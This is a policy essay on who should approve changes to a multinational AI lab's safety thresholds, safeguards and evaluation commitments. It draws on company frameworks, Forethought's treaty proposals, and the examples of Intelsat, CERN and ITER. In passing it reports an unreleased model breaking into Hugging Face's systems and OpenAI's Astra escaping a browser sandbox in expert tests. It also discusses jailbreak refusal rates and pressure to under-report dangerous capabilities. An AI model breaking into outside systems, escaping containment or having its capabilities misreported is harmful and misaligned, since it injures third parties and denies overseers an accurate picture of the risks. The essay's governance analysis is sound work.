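# Changing the Safety Thresholds and Policies of a Multinational AI Lab: Who Should Decide

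## What an AI lab's safety policy contains, and what it means to reserve changes to governments

A multinational AI lab is a proposed institution in which several governments would jointly own and oversee the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such lab exists yet, and companies make today's frontier models. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is one proposal for a multinational lab and includes a plain-English draft treaty. Any such lab would need written rules for what to do when a model turned out to be dangerous, and it would need to change those rules as the science advanced. Because there is no multinational lab to observe, evidence about who should have the power to change the rules has to come from analogies with AI companies, laboratories that governments already share in other sciences, and treaties whose technical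 content keeps going out of date.

A safety policy contains a lab's written rules on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and testing. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework, and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary. California and the European Union now impose some legal duties in this area, which the companies tend to address in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published one in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

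### From threat to decision

A safety policy is essentially a chain of if-then rules that starts from a threat, meaning a way a model could contribute to a disaster. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a disaster means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the route to harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with existing tools, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualified in 2025 were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself.

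The lab derives a capability threshold from the threat, which means it describes a level of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. Tests show whether a model has reached that level. If it has, the required security, monitoring and access measures must be in place before the lab goes further. Someone then decides whether to train or deploy the model.

For cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do that by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The worry is that the kinds of attacks that already happen would become much more common.

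The Critical threshold covers new kinds of attack, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools and working without human help, can discover zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working attacks. It must be able to do this for flaws of every severity, in many of the well-defended critical systems that people actually use. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when a user gives it only a high-level goal.

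For a High model, OpenAI requires strong security controls, protections against misuse before outsiders get access, and protections against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI listed no specific requirements for a Critical model, but wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

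OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model the policy covers before deploying it. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" can follow, in which human experts attack the model or outside evaluators study it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group bases its finding on the scores and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out each route to harm, the measures that block it and the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

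OpenAI applied the Critical-level steps of this chain to a model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. It released the model on 3 September, the date of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and 27 days after the first public warning.

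### Three parts that age at different speeds

A lab that amends its safety policy may be changing its thresholds, its required safeguards or its evaluation commitments. Evaluation commitments are promises about which tests are run, how often, by whom, and what happens afterward.

Thresholds seem to last longest, because they describe what a model could do in the world and leave open how to measure it. When OpenAI published its Critical cyber threshold in April 2025, it believed that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks. More than sixteen months later, its models had changed enormously, but it judged Astra by the same two conditions, almost word for word. This is only one threshold at one company, though, and companies do redraw their thresholds too.

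Required safeguards go out of date faster, since attackers adapt and each new model can do more harm if the protections fail. OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. On its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden cyber requests, and the next model, Astra, refused 91.5%. A policy that required only Sol's level of protection would have been too weak for Astra. Safeguards also account for much of the spending. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of training and evaluation adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so rewording a safeguard requirement can save whoever pays for it a lot of money.

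Tests go out of date faster than any other part of a safety policy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the test can't distinguish Astra from a stronger model. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the answers in training. It built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A test can lose its usefulness very quickly as models improve. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the company's scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of hacking puzzle, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

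Some evaluation commitments can last longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why the company is proceeding. That schedule could stay in place for years, while a particular benchmark may be obsolete by the next model. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it sets out its thresholds in a table but says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed them or which safeguards will be enough.

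Governments would be voting constantly if they had to approve every change to a multinational lab's tests, but might vote once a year or less if they had to approve only changes to its thresholds.

### Reserving a change

A reserved decision is one that the lab's management may not make without the member governments' approval. Forethought's draft treaty lists these as "major decisions" and requires a two-thirds vote to approve them. Whether a change to the safety policy should be reserved depends partly on the kind of change.

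Suppose a multinational lab adopted OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability, and its leadership then changed "reasonably hardened targets" to "very well defended targets". Some models that used to trigger safeguards would no longer do so. This is a loosening, a change that permits something the old policy forbade. A tightening forbids something the old policy permitted, such as letting the lab's own staff use a High model without misuse protections. A single revision can easily do both, which makes it a mixed change.

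A material change is one large enough to require approval or published reasons. Unless a policy separates material changes from minor ones, correcting a typing error requires the same procedure as rewriting a threshold. Anthropic does not make this distinction. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company issued five versions this way between February and July 2026. A company board can probably handle every change this way, but a council of governments would want a definition of material changes, and its members would have to agree on one.

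Amending the policy, which changes the rule for every later model, also differs from applying the existing rule to one model. At Anthropic, the board normally approves changes to the policy, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide about models. At OpenAI, both kinds of decision go from the Safety Advisory Group to the leadership. Governments could therefore reserve only amendments and leave decisions about models to the lab's management, or they could reserve some of those decisions too.

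In practice the boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest, as Astra shows. In 2025 OpenAI left the Critical safeguards blank and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Then, in the summer of 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI got the first worrying results on Astra. It paused some training for two weeks, wrote stricter rules for isolating and monitoring its research systems, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI released Astra two weeks later. As of 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases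 for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training runs.

So the company worked out much of what Critical safeguards should be while deciding about a single model. That could reasonably be called either applying the policy or amending it. In a multinational lab where governments had reserved only amendments for themselves, management could have said that it was only supplying a missing detail, and the governments might never have voted on the lab's most important safety standard. The founding agreement would have to settle in advance what counts as an amendment. It would also have to cover judgment calls, because a lenient reading of "reasonably hardened" has the same effect as loosening the policy, without changing its text.

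### Three answers and the facts that divide them

There are three main answers to who should decide. Member governments could approve every material change, so the policy they signed up to would stay in force until they agreed on another. The lab's leadership could amend the policy on its own and publish its reasons, leaving governments to object afterwards. Or the leadership could tighten the policy on its own but need governments' approval to loosen it, on the view that a mistaken loosening could kill people, which is worse than the delay that mostly results from a mistaken tightening.

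Some of the disagreement between these answers is about values, such as how much a government should have to trust experts it did not appoint, but much of it is about four factual questions.

- **Do developers loosen their rules when the rules begin to bind?** If they rarely do, a government veto guards against little and slows down useful corrections.
- **Is competition the cause when they do?** A lab without rivals might then feel much less pressure to loosen, and its leadership would need less watching. A multinational lab could still have rivals outside its membership.
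- **Can governments keep pace?** OpenAI had 27 days between its first public warning about Astra and the release. An approval process that takes a year would either stop such a lab or push its managers to find ways around the process.
- **Can anyone recognise a loosening?** The third answer depends on it, and it is harder than it sounds. A lab that swaps a worn-out test for a more difficult one appears to be tightening. But if it keeps the same trigger score, fewer models will reach that score, and fewer will face the extra safeguards.

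## The case for requiring member governments to approve changes

A lab's safety policy determines how much risk other people bear. No lab could compensate for the kind of disaster that OpenAI's framework covers. If a multinational lab caused one, many of the victims would be citizens of its member states. Voters can remove a government that accepted too much risk on their behalf, but they can't remove a lab's director.

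On its own, this argument would give nearly everyone a vote, because a pandemic that began with a misused model would spread beyond the member countries. Forethought acknowledges that its proposal underrepresents most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the best arrangement the US would accept.

Members have a further claim, though, because joining limits the AI they can develop themselves. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member may not train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) unless the project approves. A member state that helps pay for the joint lab therefore gives up the option of running a stricter one of its own. The draft does not mention withdrawal, and a country that resumed frontier training without permission would lose its AI-related trade.

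Suppose the Netherlands joined because the policy required strong protections on any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The lab then decides that only models capable of helping experts need those protections. The Dutch would be in a different bargain from the one their parliament ratified, and they would find it harder to leave than when they signed.

States might also be more willing to join if they were guaranteed a say. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists a low risk of exploitation as the main advantage of unanimity rules, which makes it easier to get states to join. It lists slow decisions as the main drawback. The point is plausible, but the overview is weak evidence because Forethought describes it as a rough note that took about 20 hours and drew heavily on conversations with language models.

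Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that whoever can impose an obligation can also lift it, so a person who is answerable only to himself has no real obligation. A lab whose leadership can rewrite its thresholds is in a similar position. The thresholds may guide it on ordinary days, but when they would stop a valuable model, the leadership can change them instead of obeying them. If a second body has to agree to the change, the lab has to persuade someone who doesn't share its deadlines. Publicity can also restrain a lab, since a company that drops a promise in public may suffer for it, but the lab can accept the embarrassment and go ahead, which it can't do without a required vote.

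### Who would win the votes

A vote protects small members only if it gives them enough weight. The most detailed proposal on this point is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the full version of the plan behind the draft treaty. It lists nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

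Votes are proportional to equity. The US gets 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, while major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

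Raising the lab's threshold for biological weapons would mean that fewer models trigger safeguards. If this is an ordinary decision, the US can approve it with its own 52% of the vote, even if every other country objects. The US can also block any tightening that the others propose.

If changing the threshold is a major decision, the US needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the support of at least five other founders, because two thirds of the nine founders must approve. Any four founders can block the change. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares of just under 1.9%, four of them could do this with 7.5% of the vote. The US could no longer change the threshold by itself, but it could still block any attempt to loosen or tighten it on its own.

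Most of this protection comes from counting how many founders approve, but the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix drops that test and requires only two thirds of the vote. Blocking a change would then take more than a third of the vote, and the eight smaller founders together hold 15%. The US could outvote all its founding partners if it won another 14.7 percentage points from the other shareholders.

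The position of the smaller members might be weaker still. Forethought says the US gets 52% of the votes, but that is only true if every share carries a vote, and companies' shares do not. If shares without votes drop out of the count, the US share depends on who has bought in:

| Who holds the voting shares | US share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 52% |
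| The same, but companies have bought half of the 23% | 58.8% |
| Founders and countries in good standing only | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 77.6% |

In the last two rows the US has two thirds of the vote, so under the draft treaty it could pass major decisions alone. The third row would apply before anyone had bought shares, and also if companies bought all the shares on sale. The fourth row is also possible, because Forethought's board has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment. Countries in good standing receive their shares without investing, so they may have no vote.

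Forethought calls the plan a best guess and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics. Putting the founders' test back into the treaty would easily close these gaps, but they show that one member can still be in charge under a two-thirds rule that sounds protective.

### Whether safety policy is a major decision

The proposal's main text gives three examples of major decisions: the AI's alignment targets (the values and behaviour its developers aim for), deployment, and the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The draft treaty lists nine, including the choice of company to build the AI, amendments to the treaty, and enforcement. Neither list mentions the safety policy.

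The last line of the draft commits the project to a responsible scaling policy, which a "supermajority of voting share" (two thirds) must approve. The draft includes no rule for amending the policy.

A lawyer for New Zealand would argue that anything that needs a supermajority to adopt must also need one to change, since otherwise the first vote would be worth very little. The lawyer could add that under the treaty major decisions "include" the nine items, so there could be a tenth. A lawyer for the US would reply that the treaty requires only a simple majority for "all other decisions". On that reading, the US could vote with everyone else for a strict policy in January and loosen it alone in February.

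Even then, smaller members could refuse to release a model that a loosened threshold had let through, because deploying a model is a major decision. But they would have no such vote on training a dangerous model or using it inside the lab, where theft and loss of control are already possible. A bare majority could presumably also raise the limit of 10^27 operations, because the draft leaves changes to that number to the project and does not list them as major decisions.

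Forethought's plan gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches for the project's data centres. It also splits the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that two thirds of them must cooperate to unlock the weights. These physical safeguards might deter the US from seizing the project, but they are much too drastic for a disagreement about the wording of a threshold, and Forethought itself doubts that the US would accept the switches.

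### How Intelsat divided its decisions

Forethought borrowed much of this structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US and its allies shared power under the interim agreements they signed in 1964. Each member's share of the votes was based on its use of the network, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The US started with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

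The US needed 12.5% of the votes on top of its own for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the US had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision for two months, but they could not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the US.

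Launches and contracts are technical matters, so governments have a precedent for reserving technical decisions in a joint project. The 60-day rule is also an attractive compromise because it gives a minority time to make its case without letting it hold up the project forever. The rule may suit changes to a lab's tests or the replacement of a worn-out safeguard, but it seems a poor fit for loosening a threshold. Delaying a satellite contract costs money, and at some point any decision is better than none, but waiting 60 days does not make a dangerous loosening any safer.

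Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting rules may have led the US to seek consensus, or the allies may have seldom had much reason to disagree. Disputes over AI thresholds could easily be more bitter, because the commercial and military stakes are higher.

The US gave up its dominance at Intelsat when definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped its share of the vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. Forethought's draft follows the same sequence, with an interim treaty now and a definitive one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. This timing is bad for the smaller members on safety policy, because many of the hardest decisions about thresholds would probably come while the lab was approaching AGI, when the interim terms still applied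 and the US was at its strongest.

### Approval by a regulator

CERN and ITER, two of the largest laboratories that governments share, get much of their outside safety oversight from regulators in the countries where they operate.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, writes and updates its own safety rules, and its Director-General is ultimately responsible for safety. CERN takes French, Swiss and EU law into account, but its host countries' laws apply directly only where it has no rule of its own. In a CERN safety presentation, Goehring-Crinon describes the organisation as "not subject to controls by national authorities".

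France and Switzerland, which host CERN, have a say over radiation safety there. In September 2010, CERN asked its Council, where the member states vote, to approve by a two-thirds majority an agreement with the two countries (CERN, 2010). The three parties signed it that November, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) by ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority.

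Under the text that went to the Council, CERN still writes its radiation rules, but it must submit them to the French and Swiss authorities, "including any substantial amendments". The authorities certify that the rules protect people as well as national regulations would. They also approve the methods CERN uses to estimate the effects of radiation on its staff, the public and the environment. The parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call an extra meeting. Separately, either host country can ask CERN to suspend operations to protect that country's security. Slides from CERN (2019) list its radiation protection rules, radioactive waste study, emergency plan and safety files for new installations as documents it submits for approval.

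This arrangement nearly puts the distinction between material and minor changes into practice. CERN can make small corrections itself but needs an outside signature for substantial ones. The hosts' power over evaluation methods also matters, because a laboratory that chose its own methods could meet almost any limit.

ITER has less freedom because French law classes it as a nuclear installation. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US are building the experimental fusion reactor in southern France. In November 2013, the French nuclear regulator, ASN, imposed a series of "hold points", stages that ITER may not pass without ASN's approval. One of them prevented ITER from welding together the first two sections of its vacuum vessel, a step that engineers considered irreversible (World Nuclear News, *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*).

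ASN had a year, until 1 February 2022, to examine ITER's request to go ahead. A week before the deadline, it sent ITER a letter, *Iter INB no 174* (2022), declining to release the hold point. According to ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point*, ASN wanted more modelling of the concrete slab under the machine, a fuller explanation of the maps of expected radiation, and more analysis of the welding, because the two sections did not quite have the right dimensions. ASN wrote in its annual report that it had asked for a new file with the finalised design.

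ITER later found a separate fault in the piping of its thermal shields. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* reports that ITER had to remove the module from the pit for repair and pause vessel assembly. ASN deserves only part of the credit, because ITER's own engineers had identified the misshapen sections and the piping fault forced the removal. Still, a regulator with no stake in the schedule had kept ITER from taking an irreversible step on parts that turned out to need repair.

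A multinational AI lab could copy this arrangement. Its founding agreement could require a host state's regulator to certify substantial changes to the safety policy, while the members' council approved only the framework. A regulator has permanent technical staff and doesn't need to negotiate with a dozen governments before deciding. Certification could therefore be quicker than a vote of governments, though a year-long review like ASN's would still be far too slow for many changes to an AI lab's tests.

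A host's approval is the approval of only one member. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the US, so an American regulator could be certifying changes that the American government had just voted through. France has a reason to be strict about ITER, since any radiation leak would happen in France. But a state that hosts an AI lab might gain more than anyone from a powerful model, while much of the harm from its misuse could fall on other countries.

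CERN's history suggests a partial remedy. Before 2010, CERN had a separate agreement with each of its two host countries, and different rules applied on each side of the border even though the machines formed a single system. A joint agreement then replaced these with one set of rules that both countries' authorities oversee. A lab with data centres in several countries could similarly require two or three host regulators to agree to changes.

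They would also need a standard to measure the lab's rules against. The French and Swiss authorities compare CERN's rules with national radiation law, which draws on long-established international standards. Laws on frontier AI are new and much less specific, so an AI regulator would have to rely far more on its own judgement.

### When governments want looser rules

Governments may not always be more cautious than the lab, although the argument so far is based on that assumption. In early 2026 the US government was the one pushing for fewer restrictions.

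The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions on its Claude models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

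On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused, arguing that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department made the designation.

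Other developers accepted the department's terms. On 1 May it announced "any lawful use" agreements with a group of large technology companies, the Miami Herald reported, and it had already confirmed deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Such agreements leave legislators to set the limits, but days before the announcement Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) had reported that Congress was far from passing guardrails for military AI.

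In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

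These were contract terms about what one customer could do with a model, not capability thresholds, and nobody asked Anthropic to change its tests for biological or cyber risk. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence of how a government would vote on a lab's safety policy. But it shows that a government can want a developer's limits removed badly enough to threaten the company's business, and that most developers will go along.

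This is a strong reason not to give one government control. Under Forethought's plan, the government that threatened Anthropic would have 52% of the votes. If changes to the safety policy were ordinary decisions, it could pass them alone, without having to threaten anyone.

Pressure from one powerful government is less of an objection to requiring several governments to agree. A lab director who could amend the policy alone would be the obvious person to pressure. Anthropic could at least offer to help the US department it supplied move to another supplier, whereas a multinational lab could hardly part ways with the US if it were the lab's largest owner. If six of nine founding governments had to approve a change, the US would need to persuade or pressure five others, and the director could truthfully say that the lab had no power to make the decision.

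That defence fails when the members want the same thing. Nine allies that feared falling behind a military rival might all vote to loosen the rules. A veto protects permissive rules as well as strict ones. If the policy had never restricted surveillance, the US could block every attempt to add a restriction.

### What ministers would need to know

Another objection is that ministers don't understand the subject. Few could judge whether a test of hacking ability is too easy, or whether a new monitoring system makes up for weaker access controls, so they might defer to whoever briefed them last, quite possibly the lab.

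This seems right for tests and safeguards, and it is a good reason not to put most of those changes to a vote. It is less convincing for thresholds. Setting a threshold means deciding how likely a model must be to help kill thousands of people before the lab holds it back. That decision depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, which knowing how neural networks work does not settle.

Experts disagree even on narrower questions, such as when to retest a model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compared how much "effective compute", a measure of training compute that accounts for better algorithms, could grow before companies had to test their models again. OpenAI's threshold was a twofold increase, Anthropic's was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. All three companies employed capable researchers, so the differences probably reflect how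 much caution each company thought was justified.

Governments can also hire expertise. The officials who examined ITER's welds were specialists, so French ministers did not have to understand the metallurgy. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar arrangement for an AGI project under the US government alone, in which a board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse key decisions, especially on training new models or giving AI systems wider permissions. The report also recommends that the team estimating the risks be separate from the people managing them, so that the board would not depend entirely on the project's own account.

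The members of a multinational lab would first have to agree on who appoints such a board. If appointments were an ordinary decision under Forethought's rules, the US could choose every expert on it. Giving each founder a seat would spread power more evenly, but some governments might fill theirs with loyal officials who know little about AI.

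## The case for letting the lab's leadership amend its policy and publish the reasons

The people who run a lab are usually the first to learn that one of its rules has stopped working, because they see the test results and talk to the engineers who maintain the safeguards. A government delegate hears about the problem later and secondhand, and then has to ask a ministry at home how to vote. This is a reason to let the leaders of a multinational lab change the safety policy themselves, provided they publish the new text and their reasons. Governments would still choose the director and could replace one whose reasons were bad.

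Holden Karnofsky has made this case in the most detail, although he was writing about companies. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, spent about a year pushing for a less rigid policy, and led the drafting of the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. He set out his reasons that day, speaking for himself, not the company. He was defending his own work, so some caution is warranted. But he was also criticising a design he had helped to invent, and few people have seen so closely what such a policy does inside a company.

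### Why Karnofsky turned against rigid commitments

Karnofsky thinks the early commitments rested on bad forecasts. In 2023 he expected tests to show the world fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous, which would give the company evidence strong enough to move governments. Instead, Anthropic found a wide grey zone where it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. It switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Politics also disappointed him, since strict regulation looked much more likely in 2023 than it did by 2026.

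The old policy matched each capability threshold with safeguards that would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how to build them in time. Most people took its higher levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that level of security so quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He thought it would be a mistake for one company to do that while its rivals carried on.

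Rigid commitments also led staff to concentrate on whatever the policy named. This helped with jailbreaks. Making a model resist them takes work from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models as well without a public commitment, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the attention. The effect on security was mixed. Staff focused on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that they neglected many duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

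People who have to carry out a requirement they think is unreasonable may satisfy its wording but ignore its purpose, and they may come to resent safety rules in general. Karnofsky therefore wants as much risk reduction as possible relative to the commercial burden. Critics who don't trust companies would rather lock in every promise they can get. He accepts that they have a point about motivated reasoning, but replies that a locked-in promise can also stop a company from doing the right thing later.

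Karnofsky's most troubling claim is that the old policy created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause on its own. That could have damaged the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Staff in that position have a reason to hope for a low score and to find one in a borderline case.

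He concludes that people should judge a change by whether the new rule is better than the old one, without presuming that a company that loosens a commitment has behaved badly. He wants changes to be somewhat difficult, so that companies can't easily drop a good rule for a bad reason. But he thinks that if critics treat every revision as a betrayal, bad rules will survive and companies will learn not to admit mistakes.

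The new policy relies on risk reports and on published goals that are ambitious but achievable. A company that misses such a goal is embarrassed, and the failure may come up in its managers' performance reviews, but the company does not have to stop training models. Karnofsky admits that this is a weaker threat. He expects people to work harder towards a goal they think they can reach, but says it is too early to know.

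### What carries over to a multinational lab

A government veto would probably make the problem with the tests worse. Suppose a threshold obliges the lab to stop training, and its staff come to think it is badly drawn. If the director can change the threshold, the staff can honestly report that the model has crossed it and argue that it should be moved. If changing it takes the agreement of six governments and most of a year, they will find it easier to conclude that the model hasn't quite crossed it. Testing would then become less strict without any change to the written policy, and the governments might never find out. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to separate the people who estimate risks from the people who manage them would help, though the estimators would still know that reporting a crossed threshold would stop their colleagues' work.

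Much of the rest of Karnofsky's argument is about how rigid the rules should be, not who may change them. Member governments could adopt a flexible policy and vote on each amendment on its merits. His argument supports control by the leadership only if the leaders would judge those merits better, or much faster, than the governments would.

The lab's leaders would know more than the governments, but the rule would also threaten their own deadlines. Karnofsky acknowledges that a policy like the new one depends on a company having some staff who take it seriously, and that its wording does little to ensure that the risk reports are good. He adds that a company without such staff would have abandoned its rigid promises anyway, once they began to hurt it. That may well be true of companies, but it is less reassuring to governments founding a lab, because they can't know who will be running it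 in ten years.

The record on speed is mixed. The 2026 rewrite took about a year from Karnofsky's first push to publication, even without a government vote. Small corrections went much faster. Readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic (2026) published a corrected version 37 days after the rewrite took effect. One passage referred to AI that doubles the rate of progress, but didn't make clear whether this meant progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. A council of governments could hardly have met in that time, and few people would want it to meet to settle a question like that.

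The case for leaving tests to the lab is even stronger. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in 2024 the company dropped the idea of having its board approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. If one company's board can't approve tests quickly enough, nine governments can't either.

### Who can change the companies' policies today

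Anthropic's chief executive can't rewrite the company's policy alone, because the board has to approve any change. The Responsible Scaling Officer helps to propose changes and, among other duties under the policy, makes judgement calls on what it means and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. Combining these jobs is probably efficient in a company, but in a multinational lab it would give one official a great deal of influence over what the governments heard about.

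If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But to amend the policy, the board only has to consult the Trust. On the face of it, the board could therefore amend the policy to remove the Trust's veto, even if the Trust objected. Governments that accepted a veto over dangerous models, but only a right to be consulted on the rules, might lose their veto in the same way.

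OpenAI sets out its own procedure for updates in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal duties. The Safety Advisory Group, several senior managers or the executive leadership may propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is legally responsible for its models in the EU. OpenAI titles the passage "Update and approval process" but does not name anyone in it who has to approve an update.

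The Irish board is a precedent for giving a body in one jurisdiction a formal role in supervising rules that a company writes in another. A multinational lab could have a similar board in each large member state. But the Irish directors serve a subsidiary that OpenAI owns, so they hardly represent the Irish or European public.

| Rules | Who decides on a change | When the change becomes public | Must the developer give reasons? |
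|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | On or before the day it takes effect | No, only a list of differences |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Unstated; two boards oversee material changes | Within 30 days after a material change | Yes, for material changes |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Within 30 days after a material change | Yes, for material changes |

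### What the law adds

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is the main American law on this subject. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but its duties on safety policies apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these larger developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek a civil penalty.

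A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term, so the developer initially decides whether its change is large enough to need explaining. It could easily present a lenient rewording of a threshold as a clarification.

The law makes a company's promises enforceable for as long as they stand, which is a real improvement over a voluntary policy. But the company can still weaken or drop them without anyone's permission and explain why afterwards. A lab following OpenAI's 27-day timetable for Astra could loosen a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons three days later without breaking the 30-day rule.

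Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes its framework as the public summary of the safety and security framework it maintains under the code. It promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months. If it finds that it has not been following the code, it promises to write a remediation plan and update the framework. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether its published risk assessment needs updating. OpenAI lists no step at which a European regulator approves a change.

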